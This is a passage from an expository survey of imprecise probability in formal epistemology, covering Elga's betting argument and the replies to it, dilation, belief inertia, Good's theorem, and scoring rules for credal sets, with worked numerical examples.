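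That seems right about most people, who don't follow maximin or any other exact rule. It is less convincing against someone who has deliberately adopted maximin, since she can predict her own choices as easily as a precise Bayesian can. But her betting is completely stable, and Mahtani took unstable betting to be a mark of imprecise credences. Mahtani finds that the planning and sequence proposals handle this point better, because they can allow an agent to waver in general while requiring her to be consistent about these two bets. Defenders of these proposals still have to answer Elga's argument about Sally.

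### Protecting future choices

An agent who can't predict her decision about B might still take it into account when deciding about A. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, calls a sequence of choices admissible if it is best under at least one function in the agent's credal set. Under Sud's rule, if one option guarantees that she will complete an admissible sequence, whichever permissible choices she makes later, and another doesn't, she must choose the first. Accepting A guarantees this, because taking both bets and taking A alone are both admissible. Refusing A doesn't, because she might then refuse B. So she must accept A, and may then accept or refuse B.

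The rule never looks back at past choices, so it treats Sally alike in her two situations. It does make the order of the bets matter, since the agent would have to accept B if the bookmaker offered that one first. Sud proves that the rule prevents this kind of mistake in any finite series of choices between two bets on the same claim, but it doesn't extend easily to three options. In Sud's example, a contestant on a game show chooses one of doors 1 to 3 and then one of doors 4 to 6, and receives the total payoff of the two doors. He knows nothing about H. Each cell gives his total in dollars if H is true, and then if it is false:

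| | Door 4 | Door 5 | Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13, 1 | 5, 9 | 11, 7 |
| Door 2 | 9, 6 | 1, 14 | 7, 12 |
| Door 3 | 12, 3 | 4, 11 | 10, 9 |

When he reaches the second choice, doors 4, 5 and 6 are all permissible. But doors 1 and 5 together pay less than doors 2 and 6 whether or not H is true, and so do doors 3 and 5. Doors 2 and 4 likewise pay less than doors 1 and 6. So whichever door he chooses first, he might end up with a pair that is certain to pay less than another pair. Sud concludes that Elga's argument still works in a more complicated form.

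### Acting on one credence at a time

Moss's agent acts on one credence at a time. No single credence favours refusing both bets, so she refuses both only if she switches credences between them. Moss thinks people usually can't change their minds this fast without new evidence, but that it can be rational to do so over a longer period.

Lennertz repeats Moss's example of a woman whose elderly mother will move in either with her or with her sister in a distant city. An expert will soon say where the mother would be happier. The daughter first thinks it will be with her, and refuses to trade five bus tickets, which her mother could use, for 5,000 frequent flyer miles. By the next morning she leans towards her sister's home, and refuses to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets. Making both trades would have gained her a ticket, but her choices seem reasonable, even if she knew that both offers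 were coming.

The example makes Elga's principle seem less obvious, at least when there is time for second thoughts. But it also implies that, on Moss's theory, refusing both A and B is wrong only because switching quickly is hard. Lennertz explains identifying with a credence as a kind of acceptance, like a lawyer accepting for professional purposes that her client is innocent. The lawyer can drop this assumption as soon as she leaves the courtroom. If the agent can drop a credence as easily, it is harder to see what stops her from switching between the two bets.

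Susanna Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) applies supervaluationism, which Fine used for vague words. An action is determinately permissible if every function in the credal set permits it, and determinately impermissible if none does. If only some permit it, there is no fact about whether it is permissible. Refusing A and refusing B each have this status. But refusing both is determinately impermissible, just as a man of borderline height is determinately "tall or not tall". The theory gives the verdict Elga wants without claiming that either refusal is the mistake. Its weakness is that it doesn't settle whether an agent who has already refused A must now accept B.

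### Bradley's counterexample

Bradley argues that Moss, Rinard and Sud escape Elga's problem only by ruling out Ellsberg's choices. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow. A bookmaker offers the agent bet I (red) or bet II (blue) on one draw, and then bet III (red or yellow) or bet IV (blue or yellow) on another. He puts the marble back after the first draw, and she makes both choices before seeing either result. Someone who prefers known odds chooses I and IV.

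Let b be the probability of blue, and let each winning bet pay 1. The total expected values are:

- I and IV: 1/3 + 2/3 = 1
- I and III: 1/3 + (1 − b) = 4/3 − b
- II and IV: b + 2/3

I and III together are better than I and IV if b is below 1/3, and II and IV together are better than I and IV if b is above 1/3. Moss's agent therefore can't choose I and IV while she identifies with either kind of credence. Rinard's theory makes the pair determinately impermissible, and Sud's rule excludes it as an inadmissible sequence. At exactly b = 1/3 the pairs are equally good, so an agent could choose I and IV out of indifference. But a tiny bonus on blue would then make her switch from I to II, whereas someone who dislikes ambiguity would stay with I. Maximin does recommend I and IV.

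How much this matters depends on whether it is rational to prefer known odds. Someone who doubts that it is can say the three theories are right to exclude the pair, although Bradley warns that this gives up a common motivation for imprecise credences. Kaplan's and Joyce's arguments from evidence would remain. A theory might also treat Elga's bets differently from Bradley's, because Elga's concern the same event and Bradley's concern different draws. Karge (2021) modifies the supervaluationist approach to meet both challenges.

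### When an agent abandons her own plan

Elga's agent learns nothing between her choices. Economists have also studied dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent learns something between choices and then wants to abandon her plan, even though nothing has surprised her.

Suppose an agent who follows maximin holds bet III on Ellsberg's urn, with a prize of $100. The lowest expected value of III is about $33, and that of IV is about $67, so she pays $1 to exchange III for IV. Someone then draws a marble and tells her whether it is yellow. If it is, she wins with either bet, so she is $1 worse off than if she had kept III. If it isn't, she conditions every function in her credal set on this news. Red now has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and blue between 0 and 2/3. Red has the higher minimum, so she pays another $1 to change back to III, which leaves her $2 worse off than if she had kept it.

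A precise Bayesian doesn't have this problem. If she prefers IV to III at the start, she must consider blue more probable than red, and she still will after learning that the marble isn't yellow.

A sophisticated chooser predicts her later preferences and treats them as fixed, as the maximin agent did with Elga's bets. She foresees that she would change back to III, so she keeps III from the start. This saves her the $2, but she misses out on IV, the bet she prefers. She would pay up to about $33 for IV if it came with a guarantee that she couldn't change back.

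A resolute chooser pays $1 for IV and keeps it because that was her plan. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defended resolute choice partly by arguing that people who keep their plans do better at getting what they want. The plan gives her a known 2/3 chance of winning, but once she knows that the marble isn't yellow, she must keep a bet that her rule now ranks below another. Elga's remark about breaking mirrors applies to her too, although she can say that the plan served her well when she made it.

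### Rectangular sets

In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed removing the conflict by requiring an agent's credal set to be rectangular. If a set is rectangular, we can combine the probabilities that any function in it gives to the possible news with the conditional probabilities that other functions in it give after each piece of news, and the result is always in the set. An agent who follows maximin with a rectangular set, and updates it by conditioning, never wants to abandon her plan.

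The natural credal set for Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular if the news will be whether the marble is yellow. The probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" each range from 1/3 to 1, but in the original set their product is always 1/3. A rectangular set has to allow every combination of the two, so the probability of red ranges from 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 to 1. The lowest expected value of IV is then $0 and that of III is still about $33, so the agent prefers III from the start and has no reason to change her mind later.

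To be consistent in this way, she has to act as if she didn't know how many red marbles there are, and she no longer prefers IV to III, which was half of Ellsberg's pattern. The set she needs also depends on what she expects to hear. If she expected to be told whether the marble was red, the original set would already be rectangular, because the probability of red is fixed at 1/3 and the probability of blue given "not red" can be anything from 0 to 1. Two agents with the same evidence about the urn would therefore need different sets because they expected different announcements.

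Epstein and Schneider answer that the set represents the agent's preferences and need not match the probabilities she considers possible. That removes the apparent contradiction about the red marbles, but it also means that the set can't show how much the agent's evidence leaves open, which is what Joyce wanted from a credal set.

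## How imprecise beliefs respond to evidence

An agent with a credal set usually learns by conditioning every function in the set separately, as the maximin agent did when she heard that the marble wasn't yellow. If she learns E, she replaces each function p with p(· | E) and drops any function that gave E a probability of 0.

Suppose her credence in rain ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, and every function in her set gives a falling barometer a probability of 0.9 if it will rain and 0.3 if it won't. If the barometer falls, updating each function raises the bottom of her range from 0.2 to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43, and the top from 0.6 to 0.82. If the barometer is steady, her range becomes 0.03 to 0.18. This is how we would expect her to learn. But in some cases the same method widens her range whatever she observes, and in others it prevents her from learning at all.

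### White's painted coin

In Roger White's example of the first problem, a friend knows whether some claim X is true, and you have no idea. He takes a fair coin and writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. He paints over the coin so you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it. It lands with "X" on top.

Let H be the claim that the coin landed heads, and Y the claim that H and X agree in truth value. If X is true, "X" is on the heads side, and if X is false, it is on the tails side. So seeing "X" on top tells you that Y is true, and seeing "not X" would have told you that Y is false. Take any function p in your credal set and let x be the probability it gives X. Since the toss is fair and independent of X:

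- p(Y) = p(H and X) + p(not-H and not-X) = x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2
- p(H | Y) = p(H and X) / p(Y) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x
- p(H | not-Y) = p(H and not-X) / p(not-Y) = ((1 − x)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − x

You know nothing about X, so its probability x takes every value from 0 to 1. Your credence in heads was exactly 1/2 before the toss, but seeing "X" on top widens it to that whole range. Seeing "not X" would have done the same. This is dilation, in which an event's probability range widens whichever answer to a question you learn. It happens even without complete ignorance of X, since if x ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6, your credence in heads would dilate to that range.

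White finds this absurd. When you have no idea whether X is true, seeing "X" on top seems irrelevant to whether the fair coin landed heads. He also appeals to Bas van Fraassen's 1984 Reflection principle, which requires your current credence to equal your expectation of your future credence. You know in advance that your credence in heads will range from 0 to 1 after the toss, so Reflection seems to require that it already does, even though you know the coin is fair.

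### Whether dilation is a mistake

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Joyce, answers that seeing "X" on top is irrelevant to heads only if your credence in X is exactly 1/2. A precise Bayesian with a credence of 0.9 in X should become 0.9 confident of heads, because "X" is probably on the heads side. You declined to set your credence in X at exactly 1/2, so you can't ignore what you saw. Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler also focus on the worry about irrelevance. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum add that conditioning on a claim of the form "H if and only if X" is unintuitive even with precise credences, so our surprise may have little to do with imprecision.

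The usual reply to the argument from Reflection, made by Joyce and by Bradley and Steele, is that we should compare whole credal sets instead of intervals. A function that gives X a probability of 0.3 gives heads 0.3 if Y is true and 0.7 if Y is false. These average to 0.5, its original probability for heads, so it satisfies Reflection, as does every other function in the set. Your two possible future belief states look the same only if we record just the interval for heads.

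That removes the charge of inconsistency, provided Reflection applies to each function separately, but the effect on your behaviour is still strange. If your buying price for a ticket is its lower expectation, you will pay up to $50 before the toss for a ticket that pays $100 on heads, and nothing for it afterwards, whichever side lands on top.

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) gives an example in which dilation is easier to accept. Two patients enter a trial, and a random draw decides who gets treatment I and who gets treatment II. Nothing else distinguishes them, so the probability that the first patient improves more is 1/2. Once we learn who got which treatment, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because we don't know which treatment is better. The precise 1/2 came from the random draw, which we can't rely on once we know its result. Hart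 and Titelbaum's explanation doesn't obviously fit this case, since nobody learns an "if and only if" claim.

Gong and Meng also argue that the right response to a message depends on how it reached you. Suppose a boxer is about to fight a wrestler, you know nothing about who will win, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. If the witness just saw how both events turned out, conditioning each function leaves the boxer's probability of winning anywhere between 0 and 1 and dilates the probability of heads to the same range. If the witness meant that the coin decides the fight, both probabilities should be 1/2, as Dempster's rule gives. In White's example, you know how your friend prepared the coin, and it could have landed the other way up. That matches the first reading, so dilation still seems correct there.

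Other updating rules can avoid dilation but may do something worse. Suppose one of three prisoners, chosen at random, will get parole. Prisoner A asks a guard to name one of the other two who won't get it. If A will get parole, the guard can name either B or C, and he names B with some unknown probability d. Once he names B, A's probability of parole is d/(1 + d), which ranges from 0 to 1/2. The range is the same if he names C, so A's original probability of 1/3 dilates.

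Dempster's rule instead gives A a probability of exactly 1/2 whichever prisoner the guard names. Someone who followed it would sell a $1 ticket on A's parole for $0.40 beforehand and buy it back for $0.45 afterwards, losing $0.05 for certain. Gong and Meng prove that conditioning each function separately never leads to a sure loss, but it gives the widest ranges of the three rules they compare.

### Belief inertia

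Suppose a coin has a chance of heads of either 0.8 or 0.2, and an agent's credence that it favours heads is vacuous. She then sees ten heads in a row. A function that began by giving "favours heads" a probability of x now gives it

0.8¹⁰x / (0.8¹⁰x + 0.2¹⁰(1 − x)).

This goes from 0 to 1 as x does, taking every value in between. Her credence therefore shows belief inertia, remaining vacuous even though the ten heads are about a million times more probable if the coin favours heads.

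She can't solve the problem by excluding only 0 and 1. A function that started at one in a billion reaches only about one in a thousand after the ten heads, and others started even lower. However many heads she sees, some functions remain as close to 0 as we like.

Walley was not troubled by belief inertia. He thought vacuous probabilities were a trivial model of a trivial state, and pointed out that near-vacuous priors can still lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard argues that a vacuous prior is never a legitimate state of belief. Both answers are difficult for someone who agrees with Joyce that an agent should keep every function her evidence doesn't rule out, because her evidence may not rule out the stubborn functions before she sees any tosses. Clinton Castro and Casey Hart use belief inertia to argue against Joyce's view of credal sets.

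### A nearly vacuous prior that learns

The imprecise beta model shows what Walley had in mind. It uses the beta distributions over a coin's chance of heads, but writes them as Beta(st, s(1 − t)). Here t is the initial credence in heads, and s measures how strongly the distribution resists new evidence. The agent fixes s and includes every t between 0 and 1. After k heads in n tosses, each function's credence in heads on the next toss is (k + st)/(n + s), so her range runs from

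k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

Her credence in heads on the first toss is vacuous, but she learns quickly:

| | No tosses | 7 heads in 10 | 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.636 to 0.727 | 0.699 to 0.700 |
| s = 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.583 to 0.750 | 0.699 to 0.701 |
| s = 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.350 to 0.850 | 0.693 to 0.703 |

The model avoids inertia because it isn't vacuous about everything. With s = 2, every function in the set gives a probability of at most 0.2 to the coin's chance of heads being between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent therefore considers it unlikely that the coin is close to fair, although she supposedly knows nothing about it.

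Someone has to choose s. Walley recommended 1 or 2, partly because the resulting ranges cover the answers that several standard priors would give. With s = 2 and seven heads in ten tosses, for example, the range includes the 0.667 that a precise Bayesian gets from a flat prior. This is a reasonable convention for a statistician, but the agent's evidence doesn't determine the value of s.

If she included a range of values for s, she would still be choosing a single number, because the largest value in the range determines both ends of her interval. If she set no upper limit, inertia would return. She can stay neutral about which way the coin leans, but like a precise Bayesian, she has to decide how fast to learn.

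### Dropping functions that predicted badly

Another response to inertia is to change how the agent updates. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests removing functions that gave the evidence an extremely small probability. The alpha-cut rule makes this exact. After learning E, the agent keeps a function p only if

p(E) ≥ α × (the highest probability that any function in the set gave E),

where α is a number from 0 to 1, and she then conditions the functions that remain. With α = 0 she keeps everything, and with α = 1 she keeps only the functions that predicted E best.

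Suppose an agent with a vacuous prior and α = 0.1 tosses the earlier coin, whose chance of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2. After one head, every function passes the test, so her credence that the coin favours heads is still vacuous. After two heads, the highest probability that any function gave the evidence is 0.8² = 0.64, so she drops every function that gave it less than a tenth of that, 0.064. Her range becomes 0.4 to 1, and after a third head it narrows to 0.86 to 1. The rule therefore overcomes inertia without requiring her to restrict her prior in advance. Experiments can partly settle whether it also predicts well.

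The rule doesn't prevent White's dilation, because every function gives Y the same probability of 1/2 and so they all survive. The agent also never learns anything if she applies the rule after each toss instead of to all the tosses together. The worst function gives a head a probability of 0.2, which is more than a tenth of the best function's 0.8, so she never drops any. To avoid this, she has to go back to her original set every time and apply the rule to her total evidence, which means remembering the functions she dropped in case later tosses bring them back.

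A high α can even lead to a sure loss. Consider the claim that the coin's next toss will match its bias, landing heads if it favours heads and tails if it favours tails. Every function in the original set gives this claim a probability of 0.8. With α = 0.8, her credence in it after the toss ranges from 0.917 to 1, whichever way the coin lands. She would therefore sell a $1 ticket on the claim for $0.85 before the toss and buy it back for $0.90 after it, losing $0.05 either way. This happens because she uses the same evidence twice, once to drop functions and once to condition the rest.

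### Good's theorem

Wide ranges after learning matter most when the agent can choose whether to learn. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never has a negative expected value for a precise Bayesian. For example, if the walker doesn't look at the barometer, she takes her umbrella and expects 5. If she looks, the probability is 0.5 that the barometer is falling, in which case she takes the umbrella and gets 5. Otherwise it is steady, and she leaves the umbrella and expects 7. Looking is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 6, which is 1 more than not looking.

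In general, if the possible results are E₁, E₂ and so on,

Σ p(Eᵢ) × (expected utility of the best act given Eᵢ) ≥ expected utility of the best act without learning.

This holds because she could always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. The theorem assumes that she updates by conditioning and that learning doesn't change the payoffs. Bradley and Steele (2016) point out in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that learning who the murderer is before you read *Murder on the Orient Express* does change the payoffs, because it spoils the book.

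Dilation undermines the theorem for imprecise credences. In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten white, but you don't know how they are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to choose an urn and draw a marble from it, and you can take a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The probability of black is exactly 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

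If you first learn which urn it is, your credence in black dilates to the range from 0 to 1, so the bet's expected value ranges from −1 to 3. Under maximin, you would refuse the bet and get 0. If you foresee this, you will pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

Good's theorem applies to each function in your set, but that doesn't make learning better according to every one of them. If a function treats the first urn as entirely black, learning is better according to it only if you then follow that function alone, betting on the first urn and refusing to bet on the second. But your later choice depends on the whole set, and under maximin you refuse to bet in either case.

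### A partial rescue

Bradley and Steele prove a weaker result for maximality. This rule lets you take or refuse the bet after you learn which urn it is, so you can't predict what you will do. Under the function on which the first urn is entirely black, learning could be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on your later choices. One of these values always comes from the plan that is best under that function, and by Good's theorem that plan is at least as good as not learning. So no function makes not learning better than every possible result of learning, and you are always permitted to learn.

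You are also allowed to pay to avoid learning, though never required to. Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule for imprecise credences does better, and that we should require only that a rule never oblige you to avoid free evidence. This resembles their answer to Elga's bets and has the same weakness. In the urn example, maximality lets you pay 1.4 to stay ignorant and then take a bet worth 1. You expect to lose 0.4 overall, when you could have learned which urn it was, refused to bet and lost nothing.

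In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) looks for another sense in which such agents value evidence, and proves that they defer to the opinions they would have if they were better informed. This is somewhat reassuring about their beliefs, but they may still pay to avoid becoming better informed.

### Pricing research with a credal set

In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) separates two questions about the value of evidence: how much it improves a decision, as judged by the agent's own rule, such as maximin, and how much its ordinary Bayesian value varies across the probability functions in the credal set.

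Iskandar proves that under maximin, the value of evidence is never negative if the agent can adopt a policy of ignoring it. If she has to act differently on different results, the value can be negative, and in one example it is −1/2. Bradley and Steele's example is consistent with this proof because it makes a different assumption about the agent's later choices. If their agent could commit herself to taking the bet whichever urn it was, that policy would be worth exactly 1 under every function, so learning which urn it was would not leave her worse off. She can't commit herself, because once she sees the urn, she follows maximin and refuses the bet. Iskandar's guarantee therefore applies to a resolute chooser, or to an organisation that can bind itself to a policy in advance.

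The worked case concerns a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Health economists compare it with standard care by valuing a year of life in full health at £20,000 and subtracting costs. Iskandar combines three estimates of the drug's effect with two estimates of the risk of needing hospital care and two of the risk of dying there, which gives twelve probability functions. The credal set contains these and all their weighted averages. The table shows what it would be worth to learn every uncertain quantity exactly before choosing a treatment:

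| | Value per patient |
|---|---|
| One standard choice of estimates | £329 |
| Lowest value in the credal set | £84 |
| Highest among the twelve functions | £349 |
| Highest in the credal set | £514 |
| Under maximin | £189 |

The highest value of information comes from an average of two of the twelve functions. The treatments are equally good under this average, so information about which is better is especially useful. Including averages in the credal set raises the highest value of information by £165, so the dispute over whether credal sets should be convex matters for decisions about research.

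Under maximin, the value of learning something can exceed its value under every individual probability function. Suppose there are two states and two acts. One act pays 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, the other does the reverse, and the agent knows nothing about which state is actual. Learning the state is worth at most 1 to a precise Bayesian. It is worth that much at a credence of 1/2, where she expects 0 beforehand and 1 afterwards. Under maximin, the agent values either act at −1 beforehand and can get 1 afterwards, so learning the state is worth 2. The excess disappears if she can toss a coin to choose between the acts.

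If perfect information about the drug cost £250 per patient, an analyst who used only the standard estimates would recommend buying the information. The purchase is worthwhile under some probability functions in the credal set but not others, so the recommendation depends on a choice of function that the evidence doesn't settle. At £50 the purchase is worthwhile under all of them, and at £800 under none. The best treatment also depends on the function. Under the standard estimates, the drug is better than standard care by about £150 per patient, but under a more conservative estimate of its effect, standard care is better.

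## Whether imprecise beliefs can be scored for accuracy

Joyce thinks that slight evidence can require imprecise credences. He also thinks that accuracy is the basic aim of belief, and that rules of evidence matter only because following them makes beliefs more accurate. If he is right about both, an imprecise credence about the unknown coin must serve accuracy better than a precise one. To check this we need a way to score credal sets, but the Brier score applies only to single numbers, and Mahtani reports that there is no consensus on a replacement.

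Suppose someone's credence in rain ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and it rains. A credence of 0.2 then has a Brier penalty of 0.64, and a credence of 0.8 has a penalty of 0.04. The table shows four ways of getting one penalty for the whole interval:

| Penalty given to an interval | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 1 | Exactly 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest penalty of any credence in it | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The highest penalty of any credence in it | 0.64 | 1 | 0.25 |
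| The average penalty | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| The penalty of its midpoint | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three belief states are centred on 0.5, so each gets the same penalty whether it rains or stays dry. The first method always gives a vacuous credence a perfect score. Under the second and third, a credence of exactly 0.5 always scores better than the intervals, and the fourth treats all three as equally accurate. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities for a Medical Expert System* also turned ranges into single numbers before applying the Brier score. That is a reasonable way to check predictions, but it can't show whether the assessors were right to give ranges.

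### Why no numerical score is strictly proper

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule can be strictly proper if it gives every interval a single number and gives similar intervals similar numbers.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove a slightly more general version in *Scoring imprecise credences*. They express strict propriety as "strict immodesty", which requires a rational agent to consider only her own belief state rational, as far as accuracy is concerned. If two different intervals have the same penalty when it rains, one of them does at least as well as the other when it stays dry, so it is at least as accurate whatever the weather. Anyone who holds the other interval must then accept that this one is rational too, which strict immodesty forbids. Therefore, no two intervals can have the same penalty for rain.

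A continuous score can't provide this, because an interval has two ends that can move separately, while penalties lie along a single line. An interval can change gradually from 0.2–0.7 to 0.3–0.7, then to 0.3–0.8, then to 0.2–0.8, and finally back to 0.2–0.7. The penalty is lowest at one point on this loop and highest at another. Two routes connect those points, and the penalty passes through every value in between on both, so two different intervals must have the same penalty.

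Giving up continuity hardly helps, because Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that the penalty would have to jump somewhere in every region of intervals, however small. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either. Their theorem also covers belief functions on finite sets of states.

### Whether accuracy can require imprecision

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, reaches a conclusion about rationality without assuming strict propriety. The main assumption is that no credal set is dominated, meaning that no alternative is at least as accurate in every state and more accurate in some.

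Suppose a score gives the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 a penalty of 0.16 if a coin lands heads. As a precise credence in heads rises from 0 to 1, its Brier penalty for heads falls continuously from 1 to 0, so some precise credence also has a penalty of 0.16. That credence is 0.6, and its penalty for tails is 0.36. If the interval's penalty for tails were higher, 0.6 would dominate the interval, and if it were lower, the interval would dominate 0.6. If neither may dominate the other, the interval's penalty for tails must also be 0.36. The same reasoning gives every imprecise credence in heads a precise counterpart that is exactly as accurate whichever way the coin lands. If the score also treats heads and tails alike, the counterpart of any interval centred on 0.5 is 0.5.

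Schoenfield adds that if accuracy explains every rational requirement, rationality can't require a belief state when some alternative is certain to be at least as accurate. On that view, an agent never has to have imprecise beliefs about the unknown coin.

A precise Bayesian would welcome the finding that imprecise credences are dominated, meaning that some alternative is sure to score better. Joyce can hardly accept a score with that result, because he thinks evidence can require imprecise credences.

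The argument also implies that accuracy gives no reason to prefer a credence of 0.5 in heads to the interval even when the coin is known to be fair, because the two are always equally accurate. Nearly everyone thinks rationality requires a credence of 0.5 in that case. Schoenfield concludes that someone who wants to explain this requirement in terms of accuracy should not even permit imprecise credences in cases like the unknown coin. It may still sometimes be indeterminate what attitude an agent has or should have, so this doesn't mean that everyone must have an exact credence in everything.

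### Scores that are not single numbers

Joyce answers that the accuracy of an imprecise credence may itself be imprecise. The interval from 0.2 to 0.8 would then have every penalty from 0.04 to 0.64 if it rains, and we would not have to say whether that range is better or worse than a penalty of 0.25.

Schoenfield has a second argument that covers scores of any kind. If the score treats rain and no rain alike, an interval centred on 0.5 gets the same score whether or not it rains, and so does a credence of exactly 0.5. If the interval scored better than 0.5 in one case, it would score better in both and so dominate 0.5. Calling the two incomparable doesn't support a requirement to be imprecise, because the interval still has no advantage in accuracy. Seidenfeld and his colleagues proposed a non-numerical score, but Schoenfield points out that it ranks 0.5 above the interval in both cases.

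Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that the case against numerical scores goes too far. Suppose Jim is confident that it rains often in Seattle and that Munich is in northern Germany. The first belief is accurate and the second isn't, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think that how to combine the two into one score depends on what Jim cares about. If such indeterminacy is a reason to stop using numbers for imprecise credences, it is also a reason to stop using them for precise credences in several propositions. We would then have to give up the usual accuracy arguments for the probability axioms. This is a serious problem for Joyce, who developed some of those arguments, but not for people who never relied on them.

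### Changing your mind for no reason

If a precise credence and an imprecise one are equally accurate, or their accuracy can't be compared, it is unclear what stops an agent from switching between them. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield imagine Delia, whose evidence supports a credence of 0.1 in intelligent life on other planets, but who thinks it would be more fun to believe in aliens. If accuracy scores are sets, she can find no accuracy-based reason against moving to the range from 0 to 1 (dilating), and then none against moving from there to 0.9 (contracting). Unlike White's painted coin case, this one involves no new evidence.

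Their solution is to evaluate the guesses that credences permit instead of scoring the credences themselves. Someone who has to choose between two claims should guess the one she thinks more likely, and may guess either if she doesn't rank them. With a credence of 0.1 that there are aliens, Delia may guess only that there are none. If she dilated, she could also guess that there are aliens, which she currently thinks is probably wrong, so she has a reason not to dilate. Someone who starts with a vacuous credence may already guess either way. Contracting to 0.9 only limits her to one of these guesses, so Builes and colleagues find no accuracy-based reason against contracting.

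The approach also helps with known chances. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in heads must guess "heads" rather than "the die will land on six". If her credence in heads became vacuous, she could choose the die, which she now considers less likely. But the approach doesn't support Joyce's requirement, because it lets someone with no evidence about aliens adopt a credence of 0.9 for fun.

### Letting evidence decide

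Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would replace strict immodesty with a milder principle, under which a rational agent must consider her own belief state rational but may consider others rational too. A rule that gave every belief a penalty of 7 would satisfy this, so they add three conditions:

- If every credence in one set is closer to the truth than every credence in another, the first set is more accurate.
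- Adding credences that are further from the truth than those already in a set never makes it more accurate.
- Adding credences that are closer to the truth than those already in a set never makes it less accurate.

Even then, they prove that every interval has the same penalty as some precise credence within its limits. Scoring the midpoint is one example.

They accept this result because they think a belief's precision should reflect the quality of the evidence for it, which is different from the belief's accuracy. Suppose a historian knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, and someone else believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. Their beliefs on this point are equally accurate, but the historian has better evidence. This reply is the easiest one for Kaplan, who objected that precise credences don't give evidence its due. Someone who thinks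 evidence matters only as a means to accuracy can't give it.

### Counting some errors as worse than others

Jason Konek tries to keep accuracy as the aim. He argues that adopting a precise credence on poor evidence takes too big a risk with one's accuracy. In *IP Scoring Rules* (2019), he urged researchers on imprecise probability to develop the accuracy-based justifications that their methods lacked. In *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (2023), he scores an agent by the gambles she considers desirable. The score averages two kinds of error, judging a gamble desirable when it isn't and failing to judge it desirable when it is.

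A simple score of this sort can be built from tickets that pay 1 if it rains. Suppose someone offers to sell the agent such a ticket, or buy one from her, at every price from 0 to 1. With a range from 0.2 to 0.8, she buys below 0.2 and sells above 0.8. If it rains, all her sales were mistakes, and so were all the purchases she declined. Adding up the amounts over all prices gives these totals, which are the same if it doesn't rain:

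| | Exactly 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses on trades she made | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Gains she missed by declining trades | 0.125 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Penalty if both count equally | 0.125 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Penalty if losses get 80% of the weight | 0.125 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

With equal weights, the precise credence does best. If losses get 80% of the weight, the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 beats both the precise credence and the vacuous interval. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* makes the related point that only some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule recommend imprecision.

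But the interval now scores better than 0.5 whether or not it rains, so an agent with these weights should prefer it even for a coin she knows to be fair. Builes and colleagues make the same objection to Konek's own scores, which allow some probabilistic belief states to be dominated. An agent can reasonably care more about one kind of error, but that doesn't explain why she should be imprecise about the unknown coin and precise about the fair one.

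Ben Levinstein argued in 2019 that the impossibility arguments apply only to agents who are determinately in an imprecise state. If there is no fact about which precise credence an agent has, we can score each candidate credence in the usual way, and the set itself needs no score. He suggested this can happen when an agent hasn't settled how to weigh different kinds of error. His proposal avoids the theorems, but it bases imprecision on unsettled values, whereas Joyce wanted to base it on the evidence.

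### Getting forecasters to report a range

Scoring rules can also be used to reward honest forecasts, as Brier intended. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) call a rule proper if, under every probability function in the forecaster's set, an honest report has at least as good an expected score as any other report.

This requirement is far too demanding. Compare a forecaster whose credence in rain is vacuous, spanning the whole range from 0 to 1, with one whose credence is exactly 0.7. If the probability of rain is 0.7, reporting "0 to 1" must give the first forecaster an expected score at least as good as reporting 0.7 would, and the reverse must hold for the second. The two reports therefore have the same expected score at 0.7, and the same argument works for any other number. Singh and colleagues prove that a proper rule has to give every forecast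 the same score, which makes it useless.

In their solution, the person who will use the forecast tells the forecaster how she will turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging, and pays him a share of what she gains. He then has no reason to lie, but he doesn't always have a reason to be honest, because if she averages the two ends, "0.2 to 0.8" and "0.4 to 0.6" lead to the same decision and the same payment. To fix this, she tells him only that she will pick the weights for the two ends at random after he reports.

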